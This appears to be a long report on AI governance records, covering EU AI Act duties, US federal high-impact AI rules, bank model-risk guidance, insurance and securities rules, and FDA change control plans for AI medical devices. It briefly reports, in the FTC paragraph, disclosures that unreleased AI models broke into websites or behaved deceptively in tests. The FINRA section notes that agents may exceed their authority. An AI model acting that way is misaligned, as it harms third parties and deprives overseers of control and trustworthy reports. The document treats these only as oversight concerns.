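Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the written policies, procedures and instructions must cover 13 subjects, including testing, data management, changes to the system, post-market monitoring, the reporting of serious incidents and record-keeping. The thirteenth subject is an accountability framework, which sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for the other 12. Providers may scale the effort in proportion to their size.

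If the bank later built a high-risk system, such as one for assessing loan applications, it could meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules that already apply to it under EU financial services law. It would still have to meet the Act's own requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and serious incidents.

The ten-year retention rule in Article 18 also covers the documentation of the quality management system. On a literal reading, the period runs from the original release, so the provider could discard the record of a change made in year nine after just one year. The article doesn't mention individual launch decisions, dissents or risk acceptances. Some of these may belong in the documents it does list, but the bank would be safer keeping a record of each decision for a fixed period after the decision stops having effect.

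Organisations can use ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for managing AI, whether or not their systems are high-risk. The standard calls for records of results as well as procedures. The consultancy Advisera's *List of ISO 42001 mandatory documents* includes the results of risk and impact assessments, monitoring, internal audits and management reviews, and evidence that the organisation corrected its failures. Internal audit and management review are the most useful additions for the bank, since Article 17's list includes neither. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* adds records of staff competence and a "statement of applicability", which sets out the standard's controls that the organisation applies.

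A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 would show that the bank manages AI in an organised way, but not that its assistant gives correct answers about refunds. It also wouldn't certify compliance with Article 17. European standards bodies wrote a separate standard for that, EN 18286, which took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) explains that the standard covers suppliers, changes and incidents, and shows how its requirements correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001. As with the logging standards, a provider should still check whether the Commission has cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal.

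### High-impact AI in the US federal government

The US government has tried to apply a similar set of records across its agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, which Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, issued as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It calls such AI high-impact and requires several records:

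- Each agency publishes an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt.
- An official who decides that a use on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes is not in fact high-impact must explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.
- Before deployment, the agency writes an impact assessment. A reviewer who did not help develop the system comments on it, and the person who accepts the risk must receive those comments and sign.
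- The chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. Nobody else may grant a waiver. The officer must report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.
- After deployment, the agency monitors the system for harmful effects and unexpected changes.

Small, short pilots are exempt from most of these requirements, but the chief AI officer has to certify each one and track it centrally. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system.

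The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, 445 of which agencies rated as high-impact (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in deployment lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Much of that inventory predates the April deadline. Agencies may also have had safeguards they didn't record, or recorded safeguards that didn't work.

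After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had complied (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs had completed its entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. NASA said that its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring and the independent review were unfinished. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

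Agencies hardly used waivers. The reporters found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool that the department did not rate as high-impact. Reclassifying a system was more common, probably because it removes all the requirements at once and needs no yearly renewal. Brookings matched 207 uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, and found that 32 had lost that status by 2025. In more than half of these cases, the agency justified the change by saying the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Some reclassifications look reasonable, such as those of two general office assistants at the Department of Energy.

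Other reclassifications are harder to assess because the agencies removed the evidence. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes that the department published in July. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguards it had listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, all marked "in-progress". The bank could avoid this problem by never overwriting or deleting an inventory entry and recording each downgrade as a new entry with a reason and a name.

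The "principal basis" test also gives agencies a convenient way to argue that their AI is not high-impact. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a recommendation can strongly affect the outcome without being the formal decision. Much depends on whether the official really reviews the case. An agency could check this by planting a few wrong recommendations, as the bank does with its reviewers.

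Auditors found gaps in the Small Business Administration's AI records. Requirements for the inventory had been in development since 2020, but the agency did not publish its first one until March 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, officials could not determine why the agency had not published earlier inventories, because documentation was lacking and the responsible staff had changed. A later review by the agency's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent and M-25-21 lists detecting fraud against government services among its presumed high-impact purposes. The agency agreed to all six of the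 inspector general's recommendations.

### Whether candid records create legal exposure

Some lawyers would be uneasy about the bank's launch decision. If a fraud victim lost their savings after a wrong refusal, the victim's lawyer could show the court that a senior manager had predicted the problem and the bank had launched anyway. These lawyers would advise the bank to discuss such doubts in person and write down as little as possible.

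Regulators ask for such documents. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena for gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit. The demands followed disclosures by AI companies that unreleased models had broken into websites or behaved deceptively in tests. They sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and a person familiar with them said each ran to more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI said it would engage constructively (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

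A demand for documents doesn't mean the FTC has found wrongdoing, but the FTC can act against deceptive practices. With both marketing and safety documents, it can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. If the bank advertised that its assistant "always checks before blocking a card", accepted risk R-04 would be evidence that staff knew the claim was false. The bank could solve that problem by changing the advertisement. Deleting R-04 wouldn't solve it, because customers would still be given a false promise.

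Missing records can also create liability. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Board minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and the court held that one could reasonably infer from this that the board had no system for overseeing it. A company that deliberately destroys documents once it expects a lawsuit can also face penalties, and a court may let the jury assume that the documents were unfavourable to the company.

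The bank is probably most exposed if it records a clear warning and does nothing, but then the problem is its failure to act. L-01 contains a reply to the dissent, a measurement and a limit, which would help the bank show that it took reasonable care. Without any record, the bank would have to rely on what managers remember years later. The objection is a good reason to word records carefully. Staff should record facts, reasons and uncertainty, and avoid legal conclusions such as "we were negligent", which engineers aren't qualified to draw.

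### What legal privilege protects

Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. Many countries also protect documents that a company prepares mainly for a lawsuit. If the head of card operations asks the bank's lawyer whether the bank must compensate a customer, the question and the answer are likely to be privileged.

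Legal privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. A bank can't hide when a card was blocked by putting the time in a letter to its lawyer, and copying a lawyer into an ordinary risk assessment doesn't make the assessment privileged. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although the bank had arranged for the consultant to report to its outside law firm. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even if it hadn't expected a lawsuit.

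The bank should therefore write its incident reviews as if outsiders will read them, and ask for legal advice in a separate document. If it routes every review through lawyers to keep the reviews secret, a court may still reject the claim to secrecy, and in the meantime the engineers who need the findings might not see them.

### Protecting staff who report concerns

The head of fraud claims could record a dissent in the launch decision because they were in the meeting. A junior specialist who notices the same problem needs another way to raise it, and needs to know they won't lose their job for doing so.

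The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in areas including consumer protection and financial services. Organisations with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. An employer that punishes someone who made a report must prove that it acted for another reason. US protection is patchier, but federal law protects bank employees who tell a banking regulator about a possible breach of the law.

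These laws mainly protect people who report breaches of the law, so someone who reports that a legal but badly worded prompt is misleading customers may have no protection. The bank can protect them with a policy that covers any honest safety concern, even a mistaken one. Reports should go to someone outside the product team, who records the date, the concern and the response, and keeps the person's name in a separate file that few people are authorised to read. An auditor can then check, without learning the specialist's name, whether anyone responded.

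## How banks, insurers and securities firms organise it

Most large financial firms divide oversight of their models among three groups, which risk managers call the three lines of defence. The first line is the business that uses a model and profits from it, such as the consumer lending department, and it is accountable for the results. The second line is a separate risk function, whose validators look for faults in the model. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks whether the other two did their work, including whether anyone answered a specialist's concern.

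The second line needs more than independence to be effective. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people who have the expertise to find a problem, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed.

JPMorgan had all three lines of defence in 2012, when it lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. Early that year, its reviewers approved a new risk model that roughly halved the reported risk of the trades. The bank's investigation found that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The reviewers knew about the spreadsheets, and the investigators found some evidence that pressure from the business had sped up the approval. In 2013, a UK parliamentary commission concluded that the three lines had given banks a misplaced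 sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the business.

### One credit model, from inventory to decision

Suppose the invented bank also has a credit model, C-12, which estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. The bank makes 1,000 such loans a month.

1. **Inventory.** The head of consumer lending enters C-12 in the inventory as its owner. The entry lists its purpose, its data and the $180 million of loans that depend on it. It also states that the developers built C-12 for people who apply through a branch or the bank's app.
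2. **Validation.** A validator who had no part in building C-12 examines its assumptions and tests it on loans from a year that the developers didn't use. The predictions are good overall, but among 1,000 self-employed borrowers C-12 predicted 40 defaults and 60 occurred. Chance alone would produce so large an excess less than once in 500 tests.
3. **Approval.** The model risk committee approves C-12 on condition that staff assess self-employed applicants until the developers correct the fault. The head of lending objects that this will add two days to each application, and the committee records the objection.
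4. **Monitoring.** Defaults take up to a year to appear, so the bank also counts new loans that are at least 30 days late within three months. C-12's predictions imply 60 late loans among the 3,000 made each quarter. The committee sets the threshold at 75, which random variation would exceed in only about one quarter in 40.
5. **Breach.** One quarter, 93 loans are late. The head of lending blames rising unemployment. The validator splits the loans by where the customers applied and finds that 600 came through a price-comparison website that the bank had recently joined. C-12 predicted 15 late loans in that group and there were 45. Among the other 2,400 it predicted 45 and there were 48.
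6. **Decision.** The committee keeps C-12 for branch and app customers. Staff take over the website applications while the developers build a separate model for them.
7. **Audit.** Internal audit finds that the lending department joined the website without telling the validators, although the inventory entry showed that C-12 had never covered such customers. It reports this to the board and later checks that new sales channels trigger a review.

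In step 6, the committee could instead have tripled the predicted risk of every website applicant, an adjustment bankers call an overlay. But the committee had only 45 late loans to estimate from, so the right multiple could be anywhere from about 2.2 to 4. An overlay would also penalise reliable website customers as much as unreliable ones.

The monitoring cannot show when C-12 wrongly refuses a reliable applicant, because the bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. A credit model can therefore look accurate for years while it turns away a whole group of good customers. To check for this, the bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants who fall just below the cut-off. Fifty loans a month of $1,000 each would cost about $60,000 a year if one borrower in ten repaid nothing.

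### The US guidance of April 2026

American banks organised this work around SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, until 17 April 2026, when three federal agencies replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA, describes the old guidance as comparatively prescriptive and the new guidance as tailored to each bank's risks.

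The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. A "model" now means a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce quantitative estimates. This excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them, but clearly includes C-12.

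How much work a model needs depends mainly on its materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose. C-12 is material on both counts, because $180 million of loans depend on it and the bank uses it to control credit risk. For an immaterial model, such as one that forecasts queues in branches, the bank may need to do little more than list it, watch its performance and notice if its use grows. The guidance also covers aggregate risk. If five models use the same credit bureau's data, an error in that data could affect them all.

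Two parts of SR 26-2 closely match what happened with C-12. Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with real events, as the validator did for self-employed borrowers. Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change, as they did when the bank joined the website. If performance falls outside the bank's own thresholds, its options include adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping the model. The guidance sets no numerical thresholds, and it drops SR 11-7's expectation that banks review every model at least once a year.

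Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier. As under the 2011 guidance, it should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and add controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, the bank could start using the new website model before validation is complete if it caps each loan at $3,000 and checks late payments every week. CRA advises banks to make such exceptions rare and to set a deadline for finishing validation. SR 26-2 includes neither condition, but both seem wise because a model introduced to meet an urgent need can easily stay in use for years.

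The same principles apply to models a bank buys. The bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance even if it can't see the code, and it should monitor the results itself. This is hard for small banks with little bargaining power, and CRA suggests they pool their validation work. Even without the vendor's help, a bank can run the model on its own past loans and compare the predictions with what happened. The agencies may issue more guidance on suppliers. They asked for comments on a draft in September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

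SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 text also mentioned damage to a bank's reputation. The new definition is a poor fit for anyone worried about harm to customers, because a model that wrongly refused refunds would save the bank money until somebody sued or a regulator stepped in.

Under SR 26-2, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies had already adopted a rule in 2021 that examiners would not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance, so the change is smaller than the wording suggests. A footnote adds that the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. If the bank ignored the breach in C-12 and suffered heavy losses, examiners could still intervene, but they would have to show that its conduct was unsafe.

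### What banks are told about generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 doesn't cover the bank's assistant, because it leaves the controls for generative and agentic AI to each bank's existing risk management and governance practices. CRA points out that agentic systems often contain traditional models, which blurs the boundary. If the assistant used C-12 to quote a customer a loan rate, SR 26-2 would cover only C-12, although either could cause a wrong quote. The bank would do better to validate the two together.

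The agencies plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI. In April the OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the request would come "in the near future", and in July CRA still described it as planned.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that bank examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for its members' examiners. By October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

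On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. It covers ordinary AI, which a recent executive order renamed "super intelligence". The framework has 16 components, and the OCC expects to update it regularly. It explicitly covers customer service and payments, so it is the closest thing to federal guidance for the bank's assistant.

Under the framework, examiners may classify a system by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people supervise it, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this reasoning, the assistant's power to block cards warrants tighter control than its answers about opening hours.

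The rest of the framework is much like a list of a bank's preparations before launch. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), describes a complete inventory, a record of what each system may and may not do, tested arrangements for suspending it, and reports to management on incidents and exceptions. Monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm. Nearly every sentence uses "may" or "could", and the law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. A bank can use it to predict an examiner's questions, but it does not specify which answers are good enough.

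### The argument over the lighter approach

Banks' representatives argue that the old guidance kept useful tools out of use. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said that SR 11-7 predated generative AI, left banks unsure what regulators wanted and made it harder to innovate, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026). The Bank Policy Institute argued that outdated frameworks were delaying AI for fraud detection and cybersecurity (*Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*). If a new fraud model would stop an extra $200,000 of fraud a month, a six-month wait for validation costs $1.2 million. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, credits SR 26-2 with recognising the risk of not using models, whereas SR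 11-7 focused on the risk of using bad ones.

It is unclear how much of the delay came from regulation. CRA lists other reasons banks give for adopting AI slowly, including poor data, tight budgets and a shortage of skilled staff. Some boards want an independent evaluation first.

Critics mostly accept that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, but object that the agencies removed it without replacing it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also an opinion piece, recalls that before the 2008 crisis banks trusted models that underestimated how many investments could fail together, and that few people could challenge those models. It warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents and who is responsible for each one. It adds that Congress's audit office had found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, though it was labelled guidance.

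State attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

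The change may matter most to the second line. If the validator wants the bank to stop using C-12 for website applications, the head of lending could lose sales. Under SR 11-7, the validator could warn that examiners would probably object, and in practice banks took such warnings seriously. Now the validator has to win the argument on its merits. That shouldn't be a problem in a bank where validators have standing, but it could be in one like JPMorgan in 2012, where the business was in a hurry. The OCC's November framework gives validators some questions to quote, but no requirement to back them up.

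### The UK, Singapore and EU insurance

Other financial regulators have mostly chosen to include newer AI systems. Supervisory statement SS1/23 from the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took effect on 17 May 2024, sets out five principles. They cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. A named senior manager has to take responsibility for the whole framework. The PRA's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs or outputs, so a language-model assistant could fall within it. Canada's regulator goes further and, according to CRA, treats essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model.

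The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published separate draft guidelines for AI in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. Under the draft, a firm would identify all its AI, including generative AI and agents, and keep an inventory. It would then rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The rating would determine how strictly the firm applies controls on data, fairness, human oversight, testing, monitoring and changes. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once MAS issued the final version.

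In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion explaining to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. This includes AI used in most motor and home insurance, claims handling and fraud detection. An insurer that uses a model to flag suspicious claims should keep records of the model's data and methods, be able to explain its results, and have people oversee it throughout its life. The insurer remains responsible even if it bought the model from another company. EIOPA plans to review how supervisors have applied the opinion two years after its publication.

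| Text | Who it covers | Would it cover a customer assistant? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | No | Examiners don't criticise a bank merely for departing from it |
| UK: SS1/23 | Banks with approval to calculate their capital requirements using internal models | Probably | Supervisors expect banks to follow it |
| Singapore: draft guidelines | All financial institutions | Yes | Not law, but how well a firm follows MAS guidelines can affect its risk rating |
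| EU: EIOPA's opinion | Insurers, through their supervisors | Yes, at an insurer | Explains duties that already bind insurers |

A bank that operates in several of these places will probably find it simplest to keep one inventory that meets the broadest definition. CRA recommends recording each system's purpose and the people it affects, so that the same entry can serve every regulator.

### Records at US securities firms

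Brokers have less freedom to choose which records they keep. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep communications about their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, and some other records for six years. Since 2021 the SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms that failed to keep private messages in which their staff discussed business.

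For decades, firms that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023 they have been able to use an audit trail instead. The system must record every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and must be able to recreate the original record. A hash chain alone would not satisfy this rule, because it can't restore the original text.

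The rule has no special category for AI output, so whether a firm has to keep it depends on the content and how the firm uses it. If a broker's assistant tells a customer that a share order has gone through, the firm has to keep the message as if an employee had written it. The case is less clear for a meeting summary that an AI tool writes for one employee, but the summary becomes a business communication once the employee sends it to the customer. Firms should decide what they need to keep before they switch a tool on, because many AI tools delete drafts and prompts by default.

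FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Firms must also supervise their communications. Knight Capital's 97 ignored e-mails showed that storing messages doesn't help if nobody reads them. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA suggested that firms log prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when.

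In the same report, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed their authority, and that their many steps can make a decision hard to reconstruct. It suggests that firms limit what agents can do, monitor which systems they access, track their actions and decide where a person must approve the next step. These suggestions aren't binding, but the record-keeping and supervision rules behind them are. A firm that let an agent place customers' orders and couldn't later show what the agent had done would probably have broken rules that aren't specific to AI.

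### How US insurance regulators examine AI

In the US, the states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). About half the states have adopted the NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, under which regulators expect an insurer to have a written programme for managing AI, including AI from suppliers. Regulators can ask for the programme and its records during an examination.

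The NAIC drafted an AI evaluation tool because the bulletin doesn't give regulators a standard set of questions. The tool has four parts. The first measures how much AI an insurer uses and where. The second covers governance, the third covers high-risk systems in detail, and the fourth covers the data those systems use. A regulator can begin with the first part and use the others only where the answers raise concerns. A life insurer that uses AI to decide who gets cover would face many more questions than one that uses it to sort e-mail.

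Twelve states agreed to pilot the tool in 2026. Insurers worried about confidentiality and about answering similar requests from several states. A common form could reduce this duplication if states accept one another's results. The tool relies heavily on what insurers report, so an examiner would still need some independent check.

### What the EU AI Act adds

If the bank used C-12 in the EU, the AI Act would treat it as high-risk because it assesses individuals' creditworthiness, assuming its method counts as AI under the Act. AI for pricing life and health insurance is also high-risk, while AI for detecting financial fraud is exempt from the creditworthiness category. According to CRA, the duties for these high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027.

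The table shows how far existing financial law covers these duties. It assumes that the bank both built C-12 and uses it, so it has the duties of a provider and a deployer.

| Duty under the AI Act | What a bank can do under existing financial law |
|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Article 17(4): complying with financial rules on internal governance is enough, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents |
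| Technical documentation (Article 18) | Article 18(3): keep it with the records that financial law already requires |
| Automatic logs (Article 19) | Article 19(2): keep them with the same records |
| Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26) | Complying with financial rules on internal governance is enough |
| Risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting | The Act's duties still apply, though the bank can build the first two into its existing processes |
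| Data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security | The Act's duties apply in full |
| Assessment of the effects on people's fundamental rights, before first use | The Act's duty applies in full |

Articles 18(3) and 19(2) determine only where a bank keeps its documentation and logs. The bank still has to produce both with the content the Act requires. It is unclear whether a shorter retention period in financial law would replace the Act's ten-year period for technical documentation, so keeping it for ten years is safer.

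The three exceptions in Article 17(4) cover the areas where a bank's interests and its customers' are most likely to differ. Suppose C-12 refused many reliable applicants from one ethnic minority. Late payments would stay low and every financial indicator would look healthy, but the discrimination could be a serious incident that the bank has to report. To notice it, the bank would have to compare refusals across groups and find out how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

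## How medical device makers and providers of EU high-risk systems organise it

Bank supervisors usually examine a model once it is in use, but companies that sell medical devices, or high-risk AI systems in the EU, must by law prepare documents before the first sale. Those documents can include a plan for changing and monitoring the product afterwards.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

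The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports authorising about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA's system is designed for devices that stay largely the same after approval, and a company that changes a device significantly usually has to apply again. This works better for devices such as hip implants than for software that its makers want to retrain every few months.

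Since 2022, US law has explicitly allowed companies to include in their application a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA authorises the device together with the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The final guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. The FDA's December 2024 edition had explained these parts in detail.

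The 2024 edition calls for a short list of specific changes. A company might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on new data, accept images from more types of machine, or improve results for a group of patients on whom it had too little data. The device must keep its original intended use. For each change, the company states whether software or people will install it, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often it expects to release updates.

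The developers must not have access to the test data. The FDA also asks how a company that reuses a test set will stop its developers from gradually learning what is in it. The company compares each new version with the previous one and also with the original, because small losses can add up. If a company accepted any update that was at most one percentage point worse than the previous version, six updates could make the device six points worse without any of them failing the test.

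If an update misses the criteria the company set in advance, the company should record the failure and not release the update. It can repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a hospital sending the wrong images.

The guidance is less firm about what happens after release. The FDA expects companies to monitor safety and performance, and suggests that the plan explain how the company will notice worse results in one group of patients, how it will count wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events, and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version. Because the guidance isn't binding, a company could give fairly thin answers. The FDA also does not intend to re-review changes that followed the plan when the company next applies for authorisation, so the company's own records are the main evidence that it applied its criteria honestly.

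Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar plans. In August 2026 an international forum of device regulators finalised principles for adopting them, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### A plan for a device that reads X-rays

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If an X-ray seems to show a misplaced tube, the software moves that X-ray up the radiologist's queue. A tube that ends in a lung instead of the stomach can kill the patient if staff start feeding through it.

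The FDA's example leaves the performance figures blank, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the original version detects 85% of misplaced tubes and passes 90% of well-placed ones. The company plans two changes.

| | Retrain the model to detect more misplaced tubes | Accept images from a new portable X-ray machine |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | 600 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with well-placed ones | 300 X-rays with misplaced tubes, all from the new machine |
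| Standard for release | The 95% interval lies above 85% for misplaced tubes detected and above 87% for well-placed tubes passed | The detection rate is within five percentage points of the rate on existing machines, allowing for sampling error |
| Result | Detects 552 misplaced tubes (92%, interval about 90% to 94%) and passes 1,790 well-placed ones (89.5%, interval about 88% to 91%) | Detects 240 misplaced tubes (80%), 12 points below the rate on existing machines |
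| Decision | Release the new version | Do not support the new machine |
| Record | Data, test results, approval, new version number, updated label and notice to hospitals | Data, test results, the failure and its cause if known |

The plan also needs to state what result would lead the company to reverse the first change. Suppose hospitals that use the device see 300 misplaced tubes a month. If the new version detects 92% of them, it should miss about 24. The company could restore the earlier version if the new one misses 36 or more in a month. If the new version still detected 92%, it would miss that many by chance in only about one month in 100, but if its detection rate had fallen to 85%, it would do so in more than nine months in ten.

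The company can count these misses because radiologists eventually read every X-ray, including those the software left at the back of the queue, but it needs hospitals to send back the results.

Some changes fall outside the plan even when they work well. In the FDA's example, the company uses the same images to train a model that detects collapsed lungs, and the model is as accurate as the one for feeding tubes. The company still needs a new application because the plan didn't mention collapsed lungs. In another example, a company listed a change to its software for recommending ventilator settings in its plan, but then had to use a different method for deciding which answers were correct, so it would also have to apply again.

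### What the FDA asked about performance in use

A change control plan covers changes the company makes, but a device can also get worse when the company changes nothing, for instance because a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating different patients. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) observed that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or against fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how they will behave as conditions change.

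The request's questions covered six topics: metrics, evaluation methods, data sources, triggers and responses, users, and practical barriers. On triggers and responses, the FDA asked what prompts a company to evaluate a device more intensively, and how the company defines and responds to worsening performance. The bank's escalation rule for wrong refusals would be one answer to the second question. The FDA was most interested in methods already in use at scale in clinics. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the agency stressed that it was not proposing any policy.

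The law firm Fenwick saw the FDA's request for public comment as part of a longer move towards prescriptive recommendations covering a product's whole life (*FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*). By June 2026 that direction looked less certain. The Congressional Research Service described the FDA's recent approach as "somewhat deregulatory" in certain cases, citing its updated guidance on wellness products and on software that supports doctors' decisions. The Service's summary mentions the request for comment but no resulting guidance.

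Congress told the FDA to report, within 90 days of the passage of the agency's 2026 budget, on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment. Some of those involved think its existing powers are enough. The FDA currently gives companies much more detailed advice on updating an AI device than on detecting when an unchanged one has started to perform worse.

### The Epic sepsis model

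Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, to predict which patients would develop sepsis. The FDA had not reviewed the model, which became a well-known example of poor performance in use. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

The researchers studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan's own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a risk score every 15 minutes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%, and the researchers checked whether the model had given those patients higher scores than the others.

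On the scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, the model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert level within the range that Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Model raised no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. About 88% of its alerts were false, so doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. This is probably the most useful figure, because an alert could have helped those patients.

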